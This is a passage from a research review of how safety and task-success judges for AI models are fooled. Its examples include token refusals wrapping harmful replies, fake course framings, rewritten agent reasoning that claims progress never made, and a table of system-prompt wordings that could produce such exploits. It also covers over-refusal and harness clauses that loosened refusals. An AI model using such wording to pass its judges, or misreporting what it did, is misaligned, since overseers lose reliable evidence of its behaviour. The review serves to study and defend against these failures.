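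The token refusal begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request as stated" and then presents the unchanged harmful reply as a hypothetical. It changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts from harmful to safe, and two other verdicts from safe to harmful. By these counts, the share of the 300 harmful replies that GPT-4o-mini rated safe rose from 3% to nearly 22%. An optimiser would record this as a gain of almost 19 points, but the entire gain would be score gap.

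The university wrapper presents the reply as material for an accredited course and an authorised training exercise. It flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's flip rates were all below its noise floor, so they show only that it is a noisy judge. No wrapper changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts, which is also below that judge's noise floor.

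Some wrappers made judges more accurate. Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies it had previously missed when they ended with moralising about the danger of the information, and it still caught all those it had caught before.

No single trick works on every judge, but an optimiser can still find each judge's weaknesses because it tests every candidate prompt on the judge that supplies its score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it would keep a prompt that produced token refusals, and with Llama Guard 4 it would do better with a course framing. It would drop the moralising ending in both cases.

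How often verdicts flipped also depended on the subject. The token refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 on malware and hacking. Llama Guard 4 was similarly reliable on malware under the course framing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. If so, an agent's persuasive email might be easier to disguise than its shell commands, but the researchers tested only single chatbot replies.

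### Tone without a new claim

The token refusal arguably changes more than style, because a message that opens with "I can't help" makes a claim that the original did not. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated wrappers that add a claim from those that add only commentary, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics.

The tone-only wrappers flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other language-model judge's. Wrappers that add a claim flipped about three times as many for the first two judges, 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4.

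The strongest tone-only wrapper was the ethical reflection, which flipped 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from unsafe to safe and 5 from safe to unsafe. Repeated scoring of the same original replies produced no disagreements, so the text did affect the judge. It is less certain that the text pushes verdicts towards "safe" overall, because the difference between 14 and 5 wasn't statistically significant, even before correction for the number of wrappers. At face value, the effect would add three points to a safety score. On the office assistant's 60 tasks, that is about two runs, which a search could easily confuse with chance.

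### Repeated scoring and human checks

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removed few of these errors. When GPT-4o-mini scored each wrapped reply three times, the token refusal's flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The wrapper did make that judge less consistent, as its three verdicts disagreed on 10.0% of wrapped replies, compared with 0.5% of the originals. But most of the flips persisted, and 14.4% of the replies flipped all three times.

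Llama Guard 4 was more consistent, with repeated verdicts disagreeing on only 0.33% of wrapped replies. But the course framing flipped its verdict on 11.9% of replies in all three scorings. Repeated scoring averages out random errors but not these errors, because they recur each time the judge scores a reply with the wrapper.

Two people also checked 145 items, including 100 flips, and found that the wrapper had left the content unchanged in all 145. They confirmed 90 of the flips as errors by the judge, including all those that let harmful text through. The benchmark had wrongly labelled the other ten as refusals. They contained harmful content, so the judge's new verdict was right.

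This check is only partly independent, because one annotator was an author of the paper and the other was a student in the same lab. The student labelled only 40 of the items. About half of the flips came from the keyword rule. Still, the central point depends little on human judgement, because every wrapped message contains the harmful reply word for word.

The results have other limits. The chat models were all small or mid-tier, and the replies came from chatbots already two generations old. Each of the two most effective wrappers also combines several elements. The token refusal, for example, contains both an apology and a hypothetical framing, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Nine handwritten texts are also a very small sample of what an optimiser could try in a few hundred rounds.

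### The rubric as a repair

The two GPT-4o-mini judges graded the same replies, so only the rubric can explain why their verdicts differed. The content-only rubric tells the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and grade only whether "specific, convincing, actionable harmful content is present". It cut the token refusal's flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

The generic rubric already explicitly classed a reply as unsafe if it begins with a refusal but then supplies the operational detail, yet the judge still missed a fifth of these cases. Describing an exploit in the rubric therefore does not guarantee that the judge will catch it. The content-only rubric may have worked better because it is shorter and has only one requirement, but the two rubrics differ in too many ways to be sure.

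The output limit may also have mattered. The chat models could write only 16 tokens, enough for the verdict but not for reasoning before it. The guard model that resisted every wrapper also used the generic rubric, but it is a reasoning model and could write up to 4,000 tokens. Some of its advantage may come from that higher limit.

A new rubric can also change the score for reasons unrelated to exploits. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to assess six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, the judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Most of the variation came from wording rather than from the prompts' structure or the role they gave the judge. Zhang had no human labels,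 so the experiment can't show which version is closest to the truth. A developer who repairs a rubric therefore needs to test it on labelled examples as well as wrapped ones, because otherwise a judge that is only stricter may look more accurate.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that judges assessing records of agents' actions are also sensitive to how the safety policy is worded. They kept each record fixed and rewrote the policy. Three annotators certified that some rewrites, such as moving the exceptions to the front, left the meaning unchanged. For four small judge models, these rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal instability. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the judges responded to the policy's meaning as well as its phrasing.

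Weng and colleagues also tested a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no excess flips under the equivalent rewrites. Larger judges may therefore need less protection against changes in wording. A developer who uses a smaller judge and changes the rubric during a search should rescore earlier candidates, because scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

### Stories, apologies and citations

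Two studies from 2025 had already shown that a reply's style affects safety judges' verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges trained for safety work, using 100 replies, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a list of bullet points, a news report or a story. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the original ones almost perfectly.

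The story style increased errors the most. The judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 12% of the harmful originals but 36% of the harmful stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard 3's miss rate didn't rise, but it wrongly flagged slightly more harmless replies when they were written as stories. With only 50 harmful replies, each one shifts the miss rate by two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. The rewriting was also a less controlled test than Zhou and colleagues' wrappers, because it changed the replies themselves.

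A second experiment left the replies intact but added long refusals, with apologies and explanations of why boundaries matter. When these refusals came before and after the harmful content, WildGuard classified all 50 harmful replies as safe, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the originals. HarmBench's judge resisted this version, but it missed 94% of the harmful replies when the researchers appended a much longer refusal.

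Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models from five families on picking the safer of two replies. They used 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. They added an apology, a fake citation or a closing offer of further help to a reply, or had a language model lengthen the reply without changing its meaning.

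Their two tests gave very different results. In the first, the judge compared a reply with a copy that differed only in the added text, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the copy with the apology (a net preference of 97%). In the second, the judge compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every reply from one of them. That model's win rate rose by at most 15 percentage points. The second test is more realistic, so its result is a better guide.

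The first result could still matter to optimisers whose judge compares the runs of a parent prompt and its child on the same task. The two runs may be nearly identical, and an apology in one of them might then decide the verdict. An optimiser that has each run scored separately would not have this problem.

No judge meaningfully favoured fake citations in the realistic test, and some penalised them by up to 8 points. Length had little effect, shifting results by less than 2.5 points, although people often assume that language-model judges favour longer answers. One judge, Command R, penalised apologies. A person guessing at a judge's weaknesses would often be wrong, but an optimiser can easily test its guesses.

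Agreement with human annotators did not predict which judges would resist the added text. If most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that has learned to associate apologies with safety will agree with the annotators for the wrong reason. Its accuracy will drop only when apologies also appear in unsafe replies, a change that a prompt optimiser could produce.

### Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning

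All of the tests that altered the judged text itself used chatbot replies. A judge scoring an agent's record can check the agent's remarks against its recorded actions, which should make misleading wording less effective.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this with agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel. The record of a run contains screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning at each step. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning in failed runs and left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so a judge that relied on them should not have changed its verdict.

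In one run, the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the original run a failure. When the reasoning was rewritten to include claims that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed it, the judge passed the run, even though the record still showed the click on 31 March.

The researchers tried five kinds of rewriting. Two changed only the style. One made the agent sound confident, and the other made it sound careful and methodical. The other three changed the content. One invented progress, one blamed the website for problems that never occurred, and one reinterpreted the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfil it.

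Nine judge models that can read images assessed 800 runs. Invented progress raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge rates as successful, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Confident language typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. Invented progress reversed 41.8% of GPT-4o's failure verdicts. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase, not 90 percentage points.

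A judge's accuracy on the original runs did not predict how well it would resist the rewriting. Models with stronger visual reasoning, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, resisted it better but were still affected. Before any rewriting, o4-mini wrongly passed only 6.4% of failed runs. Rewriting that blamed the website added 7.5 points, more than doubling the rate. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, so poor reading of screenshots wasn't the only cause of the errors.

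These judges scored task success, not safety, and the results may not carry over directly. A safety judge may be more suspicious, and its rubric may point it towards particular actions. But a judge can make the same mistake by accepting "the user approved this deletion" as by accepting "the system has confirmed the date". In a more closely related test, reported in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small judge of single agent actions missed 3.7% of violations in ordinary form but 88.9% when they came with text designed to make them look safe. The judge had only about three billion parameters, and this was the most effective text in the test, so the 88.9% figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

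### Warnings, longer deliberation and hidden reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* also tests several remedies. The simplest was to tell the judge not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly and to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. This reduced the increase caused by invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and only from 36 to 32 for the weaker Pixtral 12B. A rubric listing each task's key requirements also helped some judges, but less consistently.

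Majority voting gave modest protection here too. Using 32 judgements instead of 4 reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false positive rate under invented progress from about 93% to 84%. These figures appear to be relative to its starting rate. More reasoning tokens helped Claude Sonnet 4 up to a point, after which adding more made little difference.

The most thorough remedy is to hide all of the agent's reasoning from the judge, including the text that misleads it. But the judges also used honest reasoning to understand what the agent was doing. Without it, they recognised fewer of the successful runs, by up to about 13 points for o4-mini. Remedies that made judges harder to mislead generally also made them miss more successful runs, which suggests that the remedies mostly made judges stricter rather than better at telling true claims from false ones. For a safety judge, the equivalent error would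 be a false alarm on a safe run, and an optimiser might respond to false alarms by making the agent refuse more.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that wording can change a judge's verdict even when the judge has tools for checking the agent's work. Adding a single, plainly worded statement of an earlier verdict to the judge's prompt overturned many correct verdicts, with every judge model and on all five datasets. The proprietary models often gathered the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then changed their verdict to match the one in the prompt. Because the statement was in the judge's own prompt, the experiment does not show that a claim in an agent's output would have the same effect.

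Some benchmark designers try to anticipate particular tricks. The judge in *Risky-Bench* (2026) reads the full log of an agent's run, including tool calls and their results. For attacks hidden in tool outputs, the judge is told that any system notice or administrator's demand found there is forged. This is sensible when the designers know the attack in advance, but an optimiser can look for wording that the instructions don't cover.

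### A system prompt that asks for confidence

One experiment in *Gaming the Judge* comes closest to prompt optimisation, because the researchers changed an agent's system prompt instead of editing its output. They ran two GPT-5 mini agents on 50 web tasks. They gave one a standard prompt, which included an instruction to mention anything unexpected. They told the other to use confident, expert language and present problems as minor.

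The two agents completed nearly the same share of tasks. GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points, and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9. The prompt probably didn't cause all of this gap, since GPT-4o wrongly passed 29% of failed runs in the main experiment without any rewriting. Even so, the judges scored the confident agent substantially higher than the other agent.

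This case is like prompt B, but with a real agent. However, people wrote the instruction deliberately, whereas an optimiser would have had to find it on its own. Also, 50 tasks are too few to rule out a small change in true success.

### Four kinds of judge exploit

The wordings that worked in these studies fall into four groups. For each group, the table gives an invented instruction that could lead the office assistant to produce such text. The idea that a system prompt could produce these exploits is an inference, and only confident tone has been tested directly.

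| Kind | What the judge reads | Evidence | A possible instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signals | The agent seems to decline, but the harmful content or action remains | Zhou and colleagues; Eiras and colleagues; Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | "Begin by stating what you will not do." |
| Benign context | A legitimate purpose or permission appears to cover the behaviour | Zhou and colleagues | "Give the business reason for each action." |
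| Tone | The agent sounds careful, ethical or confident | Zhou and colleagues; Eiras and colleagues; *Gaming the Judge* | "Discuss the risks calmly and show that you are in control." |
| Claimed progress | The agent reports steps or results that did not happen | *Gaming the Judge* | "Confirm that all safety checks are complete." |

The groups overlap. A token refusal followed by a hypothetical framing combines the first two, and invented progress is usually reported in a confident tone. A search could also find wording that fits none of the groups. For example, the production search described by Wahi found wording that imitated its judge's vocabulary.

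All four instructions would look reasonable to a reviewer, and any of them might make the agent safer. An assistant told to begin with what it will not do may actually refuse, and one told to confirm its safety checks may carry them out. The wrapper experiments rule out this possibility because they keep the reply fixed, whereas a system prompt comes before the agent acts and can change what it does. The same instruction could therefore make one model safer and produce a judge exploit in another.

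Models that refuse an unsafe request in chat may still act on it when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares responses to the same kinds of unsafe request in both settings. In some cases, models made an unsafe tool call for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A judge that treats a written refusal as evidence of safe behaviour would be relying on a weak signal even before a prompt optimiser began to select for refusals.

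Claimed progress is the easiest of the four to check without a judge. If the assistant reports that it scanned an attachment or asked the user for approval, the log should contain a matching tool call or message. Benign context is harder to check, because a program can look up whether someone gave permission but not whether a stated purpose is sincere. Tone can't be compared with anything in the log, so a developer can only check whether the unsafe actions have become less frequent.

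## A harness optimised for safety: Enmo Safety

The wording tests did not involve a search. *Enmo Safety*, a November 2026 draft by Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, engineers at Intel, is the closest example of a search that optimises safety on its own. It describes a program that edits a model's harness round by round to reduce unsafe behaviour without increasing over-refusal. A language model does most of the scoring, and the weights never change.

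This is direct but small-scale evidence about prompt optimisation for safety. Most of the test items are chat requests, and in the agent tasks the model writes its tool calls as text and nothing executes them. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so there is no independent measure to compare with the judge score.

### One edit at a time

The harness first searches each request for patterns that suggest a harmful purpose, a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) or a prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document that the model reads for someone else). It also gives the request a risk score from 0 to 4. It then extends a standing safety prompt with guidance that matches what it found. It puts any outside document between tags and tells the model to treat the contents as data, a technique called spotlighting. If the risk score is high and the model still answers with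 steps or code, the harness replaces the answer with a refusal.

The items come from six public benchmarks. Three contain harmful requests, in one case wrapped in jailbreaks. The other three cover prompt injections, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and agent tasks, half of which are harmful.

In each round, the program runs the model on a feedback set of 20 items per benchmark and collects its failures, which include harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals). The reflector reads up to eight failures and proposes one edit, such as a new pattern or a new clause in the safety prompt. For each failure it sees the prompt and the risk assessment, but it sees part of the model's reply only if the failure is an over-refusal.

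A program then checks the wording of the edit. It rejects text longer than 500 characters and phrases that plainly weaken safety, such as "always comply" or "regardless of harm", and tells the reflector why. The reflector gets up to three attempts. If an edit passes, the old and new harnesses both run on a dev split with another 20 items per benchmark. The new harness replaces the old one only if

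unsafe(new) ≤ unsafe(old)

over-refusal(new) ≤ over-refusal(old) + 2 points

and at least one of the two rates has fallen. Otherwise the program restores the old files exactly. Khan and colleagues took the idea of small, reversible edits from SafeEvolve, which also trains the agent's own model. They added a red-team model that rewrites harmful prompts the harness has already handled into harder ones for later rounds.

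The judge is never the model under test, which stops a model from scoring its own replies. The engineers had only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and ran the first search on Haiku, so GPT-5.3-Codex must have been the judge. It was also the reflector, so it scored the effects of its own edits. But the reflector had little chance to learn how the judge scores, because the material it read did not include the judge's comments.

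### The first generation

Over seven rounds, the reflector proposed 11 distinct edits. The text checks rejected five and the dev split rejected four, including two that would have raised measured harm. The two that passed were clauses meant to make the model refuse fewer harmless agent tasks.

The first, in version 4 of the harness, is an instruction not to refuse a request outside the listed categories of harm on general legal or terms-of-service grounds. Over-refusal on the dev split fell from 33.3% to 26.7% (from 10 items to 8). The second, in version 8, is an instruction to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox. Over-refusal did not change, but unsafe behaviour fell from 1.1% to 0.0%, a difference of one item out of 90. The program therefore accepted a clause meant to reduce over-refusal because one attack item improved. Nothing in the clause explains that improvement,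 and selection luck is a more likely cause.

The acceptance rule was so sensitive that it rejected version 4's clause at the first attempt because a platform error had left one dev item missing. The rule counted one unsafe reply in 89 as a rise from one in 90. The engineers changed it to compare only items scored under both harnesses.

They then ran the evolved harness on a test split that the search had never used, with 25 items per benchmark. The table also shows results for the handwritten harness the search started from. All figures are percentages.

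| | Haiku: none | Haiku: starting | Haiku: evolved | Codex: none | Codex: starting | Codex: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Injected instructions followed | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Harmful agent tasks completed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| All attacks, unsafe | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
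| Harmless requests refused | 25.2 | 28.8 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The safety gain on the dev set did not carry over. Haiku was unsafe on 1.8% of attacks with the evolved harness, the same as with no harness and twice the rate with the starting harness. Compared with no harness, Haiku followed fewer injections but answered more harmful requests, which left the total unchanged.

None of these differences is statistically significant. Khan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose result changed and calculates the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if changes in both directions were equally likely. Compared with no harness, the evolved harness fixed three items on Haiku and broke two (p = 1.0). On GPT-5.3-Codex, it fixed four and broke ten (p = 0.18). The GPT-5.3-Codex result is still worrying because harm rose on every benchmark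 of harmful requests. That model had only one run per condition, while Haiku had three.

### Clauses that acted as permissions

Every harmful reply Haiku gave with the harness was either persuasive political misinformation or unlicensed professional advice inside a fictional story. Without the harness, it refused these requests. Haiku apparently stopped refusing them because the safety prompt and both new clauses told it not to refuse anything outside a list of serious harms, and misinformation was not on the list.

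The text checks could not prevent this because they look for dangerous phrases, and a sentence that restricts refusals to serious harm contains none. The dev split could not prevent it either, because the items used in the search did not include the fictional framing and no misinformation item had failed there. On the test split, fictional framing succeeded 13.3% of the time with the evolved harness and never without a harness.

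The clauses changed what the model did rather than exploiting the judge, and the judge recorded the harm once the test items included it. The case resembles prompt C in the worked example, where the judge's verdicts were right but the score left out something the developer wanted, although prompt C led to too many refusals rather than too few.

For a second search, the engineers wrote a fuller list of harms. They let the harness add a clause encouraging helpfulness only when its patterns found no sign of danger. An edit had to fix at least two dev items in total without raising harm on either model. Four rounds added two more helpfulness clauses and produced version 12. Dev failures of both kinds fell from 29 to 22 on Haiku and from 8 to 4 on GPT-5.3-Codex.

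On fresh test items, version 12 did slightly better than the harness this search started from. It compared less favourably with using no harness. Haiku's unsafe rate fell from 3.1% to 0.0%, but it refused 61.5% of harmless agent tasks, up from 42.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe rate rose from 4.5% to 5.4%. Spotlighting alone, without a safety prompt, gave unsafe rates of 0.0% for Haiku and 2.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Again, no difference was significant.

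One of version 12's clauses reads "do not refuse automation requests for copyright/TOS/spam or reputational concerns". Khan and colleagues say they would not release it without human review. If the patterns miss a request to send spam or harass someone, the clause tells the model to comply.

### Errors in the judge and the refusal detector

The engineers then read each recorded failure and found that the judge had scored some of them wrongly. In the injection tests, the model has to summarise a customer's message in one sentence, and the message contains an injected question or instruction. If the summary mentioned the question, the judge often recorded that the model had followed the injection. This error accounted for most of the injections that GPT-5.3-Codex was recorded as following under version 12 and under spotlighting. After the engineers corrected the judge's instructions, GPT-5.3-Codex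 followed no injection in any condition on a new set of items.

This casts doubt on the first generation's result for the same model, where recorded injections fell from 24% to 16%. The harness may only have led the model to mention the injected text less often, in which case the eight-point gain came from the judge's errors. However, the handwritten starting harness produced the entire fall, so the search did not find this way of raising the score. A longer search might have found it, for instance by adding a clause that tells the model to leave instructions out of its summaries.

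The other fault concerned over-refusal. A simple detector looked for refusals in the opening of each reply, and the model judge also read a sample of the replies it had labelled. Their agreement can be expressed as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 410 replies from the first generation, the detector and the judge agreed 52.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. In the second, agreement was 30.6% and kappa 0.05. The detector missed refusals that steered the user towards something else instead of opening with "I can't".

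The scores used the judge's labels for harmful requests but only the detector's for harmless ones, so half of the acceptance rule depended on labels that the judge barely supported. Version 4's clause entered the harness because the detector counted two fewer refusals. The detector also found that GPT-5.3-Codex refused no harmless requests when it had no harness. Khan and colleagues argued that the clauses did only harm on this model because it had no over-refusal to reduce. But the judge later labelled every reply to a different set of harmless requests and found a refusal rate of 13.3%, so this explanation may rest on the detector's mistakes.

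Even a correctly labelled refusal could reflect a lack of working tools rather than caution. Many of the refusals of harmless agent tasks were remarks such as "I can't execute tools", which were true because the tools existed only as text. Version 8's sandbox clause is an instruction to ignore this limitation. It begins "For benchmark tool-use tasks" because the reflector's input contained only benchmark failures.

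The engineers found these errors by reading failures, which could only show them safe replies that the judge had marked unsafe. A judge exploit produces the opposite error, an unsafe reply that the judge passes. Enmo Safety contains no proven judge exploit, but nobody checked the successes, where one would appear. The search was also small, with 11 proposals in the first generation compared with up to 1,600 in a default OPRO run, so it tested the judge's weaknesses only lightly.

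### A holdout of 290 items

After the judge was corrected, the engineers wrote four new versions of the harness by hand and ran them through the same test on the dev split, but all four failed. One version replaced the long safety prompt with a two-sentence prompt for requests with no detected risk. With that version, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe replies on the dev split rose from two to eight. The new ones were on agent tasks that the patterns had not flagged, such as posting a fabricated exposé of a company. The long prompt had evidently given some protection that neither the patterns nor spotlighting could replace.

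They also ran each model once per condition on 290 items that no earlier step had used. The results (in per cent) include those for the rejected version that had come closest to passing.

| | No harness | Spotlighting only | Version 12 | Rejected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, unsafe | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, unsafe | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Haiku, harmless requests refused | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
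| GPT-5.3-Codex, harmless requests refused | 13.3 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

These are the best figures for version 12, but they are hard to attribute to the search. Haiku's improvement came from injections, which fell from 10% to zero, and spotlighting alone achieved the same unsafe rate. GPT-5.3-Codex improved mainly on harmless agent tasks, where refusals fell from 32% to 8%. Version 12 fixed ten items and broke three on GPT-5.3-Codex (p = 0.09), and fixed eight and broke three on Haiku (p = 0.23).

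The rejected version matched or beat version 12 on every line. It had failed on the dev split because Haiku gave three unsafe replies instead of two. With so few items, a difference of one reply was enough to accept version 8 and to reject what may have been a better harness. Khan and colleagues did not reinstate the rejected version, because one run on the holdout could be misleading in the same way.

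### Six models

A safety harness has little to improve in two models with strong built-in refusals, so the engineers ran version 12 on six models with 300 new items, 225 of them attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were the judges.

| Unsafe rate (per cent) | No harness | Version 12 | p, none against version 12 | Spotlighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9 | 7.1 | 0.035 | 11.6 |
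| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 3.6 | 0.036 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 0.238 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.000 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.210 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.648 | 2.7 |

The harness helped most where the model was least safe to begin with. This pattern is plausible and more informative than the two low p-values, which come from a set of 18 tests. If the harness had no effect, about one of those tests would fall below 0.05 by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.003. Spotlighting alone stopped every recorded injection on all six models.

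The pattern matching seems to have contributed little. It flagged 38.7% of attacks, and the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than the rest. Simple disguises, such as leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits), reduced the share it flagged to 0.4%.

These disguises also made the helpfulness clauses a weakness. When the patterns find nothing, the harness sends the model a message that no sign of harm was detected and that it should complete the task. The patterns caught only 4 of 25 harmful agent tasks even in plain text, so the model received this message with most harmful tasks. On attacks in leetspeak, Haiku 5.5 completed none of the harmful agent tasks without a harness and 16% with version 21, which is version 12 plus two patterns. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the rate rose from 12% to 28%.

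A new wording that no longer implies the request is safe lowered these rates to 0% and 8%. But refusals of harmless agent tasks rose by 4 to 28 points on the four models where the engineers removed or reworded the clauses. The clauses had made the models more helpful but less safe, and the dev split was too small and too plainly worded to show the loss of safety. The engineers adopted the new wording in version 22, which has not been through the dev test.

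### Other harnesses evolved against model judges

Several other groups have let a program rewrite an agent's harness for safety. The most relevant ones left the agent's weights unchanged and checked the result with a judge that the search had not used. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a larger automated search from August 2026, but its methods retrained the models, so it is not among them.

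*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evolved a system prompt, a set of rules, a memory of past failures and a tool policy for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the full record of each run. The search ran for 20 rounds on 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky agent tasks, and the final figures come from 185 others. Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time with no defence, 8.6% with the handwritten starting harness and 5.5% with the evolved one. As with Enmo Safety on injections, most of the reduction came from the handwritten part.

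The evolved harness also did better on AgentHarm, a different benchmark judged by GPT-4o, where the harm score fell from 19.8% under the starting harness to 9.8%. An exploit that worked only on GPT-5.5 would not have produced this result, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. However, two model judges can share a weakness, and the study has no human labels. The program also checks whether each edit is a shortcut aimed at the evaluator before testing it. None of the paper's ablations removes this check, so its effect is unknown.

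One of SHE's accepted edits shows how a harness can alter the evidence the judge reads. In the failing run, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent went into the app store and tried to install one. The edit blocked such actions and added a detector that rewrites any reply in which the agent claims to have downloaded or installed an app. Here the rewriting makes the record more truthful, but an optimiser that can edit replies after the agent has written them could also make the record less truthful.

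In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately used one guard model, AgentDoG, to judge safety during the search and another, ShieldAgent, to score the final harness on Agent-SafetyBench. Averaged over four agent models, attack success fell from 51.4% to 28.5%, and the share of achievable tasks that the agent completed safely and successfully rose from 44.5% to 58.4%. In a separate rescoring, attack success fell from 55.8% without a defence to 27.4% with the harness with ShieldAgent as the judge, from 46.0% to 27.1% with GPT-5.1, and from 50.4% to 26.6% with GPT-5.6-luna.

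This is better evidence of safer behaviour than Enmo Safety provides. The judges often disagreed on single cases (AgentDoG and GPT-5.6-luna gave the same safety verdict only 69% of the time), yet attack success fell by more than 40% according to all three, so mistakes peculiar to AgentDoG cannot explain the drop. But the rescoring leaves out AgentDoG, so we cannot tell whether the search raised AgentDoG's score by more than the others'. The choice of judge also affected the resulting harness. In one variant of HASTE, replacing only the judge of usefulness during the search raised the final attack success rate from 26.0% to 33.9%, although results also varied by several points between runs.

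Many of HASTE's edits are code that blocks tool calls, so they change what the agent does, not only what it says. One agent, asked to raise a power grid's peak load to 8,000 kW, now looks up the legal range, finds that it ends at 7,000 and refuses. Some of the generated rules are easier to satisfy. In one simplified example from Xiong and colleagues, any earlier read-only call unlocks the tools that change things, and in another even a failed look-up counts. An agent could satisfy such a rule with an irrelevant query, and its record would then appear to show a check before every action. A stricter generated rule requires evidence that matches the person or amount concerned.

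The harnesses from HASTE and SHE also worked on models other than the one used in the search, whereas Enmo Safety's first clauses did harm on a second model. HASTE and SHE mostly added restrictions, which may explain the difference. A restriction that a model doesn't need does little harm to safety, but a permission is safe only if the model is already cautious enough. Matching the harness to the model may still help. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports separate searches for each model and type of task, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only a light policy and two model-run checks, while the less safe GLM-5 needed more fixed rules.

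A rival group's test of SHE was less encouraging. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted SHE to update after every task in a stream of 1,024, then froze the harness and tested it on 300 held-out tasks, two-thirds of them from unfamiliar scenarios. Unsafe outcomes rose from 24.1% on the stream to 29.2% on the held-out tasks. An unchanging guard model went from 28.1% to 24.3% on the same two sets, so the held-out tasks were not harder in general. At least in this adapted form, SHE had learned something specific to the stream. Cheng and colleagues' own evolved harness, with its guard model's weights frozen, had unsafe outcomes on 18.0% of the stream and 7.7% of the held-out tasks.

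## A production loop that learned its judge's vocabulary

None of these safety searches produced a proven judge exploit, but a search with a different objective did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is a field report by one engineer, Vansh Wahi, who ran prompt optimisers in production for several months in 2026. The optimisers rewrote instructions for agents that review contracts and check clauses against company policy, and for a judge that rates code. Because the objective was compliance and quality rather than agent safety, the report is direct evidence about optimising prompts against a model judge but only indirect evidence about safety judges.

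Wahi used ten test suites, nine of legal and commercial documents and one of code. The largest has 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. Every agent and judge came from one family of proprietary models, so some of the faults may be specific to that family. Each pass rate comes from one run. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case, but in the smallest suite one case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points. The systems run on internal infrastructure that Wahi cannot release, so nobody else can reproduce the figures.

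### A preamble full of the right words

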